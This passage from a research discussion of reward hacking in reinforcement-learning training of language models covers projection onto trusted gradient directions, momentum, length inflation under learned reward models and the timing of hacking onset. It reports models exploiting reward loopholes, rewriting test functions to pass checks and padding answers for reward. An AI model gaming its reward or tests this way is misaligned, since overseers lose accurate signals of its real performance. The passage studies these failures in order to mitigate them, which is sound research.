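where Λ is a diagonal matrix that gives more weight to the stronger directions. Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within some 50 steps by using the loophole. With K = 1 the model didn't reach that level in 400 steps, and with K = 5 or 10 it held out until about step 200. The table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole.

| Method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
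|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Most of the benefit came from avoiding the collapse. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given 0.505, at most 0.036 below the best projected run. The limited number of test problems (1,498) alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.013. The batch sizes imply that an epoch lasted about 95 steps, so the two-epoch scores for K = 5 and 10 were measured just before those runs approached the hacking regime. The gradient penalty of Ackermann and colleagues limited reward hacking in their own experiments but only delayed it here.

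### An argument about turning points

These observations suggest how extrapolation and momentum might affect reward hacking, though nobody appears to have tested this. If a run begins in a sound direction and later turns toward an exploit, extrapolating along the early direction may delay the turn. Momentum with a long gradient memory may also slow the turn, as in the earlier example of a flaw that appears late in training, but afterward it would carry the model further into the exploit.

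Suppose the gradient has constant size and points in a sound direction for 50 steps, towards an exploit for the next 50, and in the sound direction again for 50 more after someone repairs the reward. The table shows how far the weights move towards the exploit, measured in plain gradient steps, with normalized momentum and bias correction.

| Period | No momentum | μ = 0.9 | μ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
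| While the reward is flawed | 50 | 41 | 16 |
| After the repair | 0 | 9 | 20 |

With μ close to 1, more of the movement towards the exploit happens after the repair than before it. But during the flawed period the weights also continue in the sound direction, by 9 steps' worth at μ = 0.9 and 34 with μ close to 1. If that direction still improves the model, gold reward could be higher at equal KL, so memory might improve the gold-KL curve as well as delaying the decline. Real gradients also change with the policy, and frequent use of an exploit tends to strengthen the gradient towards it, so a small initial delay could grow.

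Extrapolating saved models has a similar limit. A line through checkpoints from before the turn points away from the later exploit. If the last checkpoint comes after the turn, the line points partly towards the exploit, so ExPO could amplify it.

The timing of hacking in programming-style tasks partly supports this picture. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, when cheating began, true reward levelled off in two models and fell in two others. But in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two models tried to rewrite the test function from the first step. These attempts failed, so between about steps 10 and 25 the models tried to solve the problems properly, then returned to rewriting the tests with a method that worked. The pattern held over five seeds. The gradient presumably pushed away from hacking while the attempts failed, so the early direction may still have been sound.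 However, the training reward alone wouldn't have shown when that changed.

### When the flaw is there from the start

Learned reward models pose a harder problem, because the early direction may already reflect a flaw in the reward model. In the proof by Wang, Liu and colleagues, the fixed direction is an average over responses that earned reward at the start of training. An exploit that the starting model never uses contributes nothing to that average, but a reward model's preference for long answers can affect it from the first step, since the starting model already writes answers of different lengths.

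In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's reward gain came from length. They grouped answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, answers grew from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain occurred within bins. That share was 27% for a dialogue dataset and 53% for technical questions. When they replaced the reward model with a score for length alone, the trained policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO.

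Newer reward models haven't stopped answers from growing longer during training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 chat models with GRPO and a 2025 reward model, and length rose throughout training. The 4-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score rose from 66.6 to 85.8, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 40.1 to 33.9 as its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), mean length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens under a fixed learned reward, but only from 553 to 648 when training kept updating the reward.

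When answers grow steadily longer during training, there is no sign of a change in direction that memory of earlier updates could counteract. Extending the early direction would add to any real improvements but also make answers longer still. In the three-response bandit, an extreme case, the path never bends and gold reward still peaks and falls, so a straight path isn't evidence of a sound reward. Projection onto trusted directions might still help, since those directions come from clean examples rather than the early part of the run, but only if the clean examples don't teach the same preference for length.

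### Cause and untried rewards

The turn in the weight path that Deng, Huang and colleagues measured may be a result of hacking rather than its cause. Ordinary training was already exploiting the loophole heavily by step 50, so a comparison of steps 20 and 80 spans the onset of hacking and can't show which came first. Learning any second skill, even one that wasn't an exploit, might also turn the path. The projection experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the direction of training and hacking started later. But it also removed most of each gradient and used clean examples that the other methods didn't. Without a comparison to the same number of random directions, it's unclear how much the choice of direction mattered.

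Single runs also give an unreliable estimate of when hacking starts. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs on programming problems with two loopholes and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses hacked. Onset depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per prompt, and a higher initial rate of hacking didn't always lead to earlier onset. Even with identical settings, the median onset of five runs differed from that of five others by 24% on average. The experiments didn't vary momentum, although the paper's simulator of these runs includes a smoothing term like a gradient EMA.

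Almost all the path measurements come from RLVR, and Wang, Liu and colleagues leave open whether training with learned reward models is equally linear. The results may not hold for DPO either. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), DPO's weight changes were nearly perpendicular to those of supervised methods and spread over more directions, so a rank-1 fit would probably capture less of the change. The DPO run also used a tenth of the learning rate and about a fortieth of the data, which may explain part of the difference.
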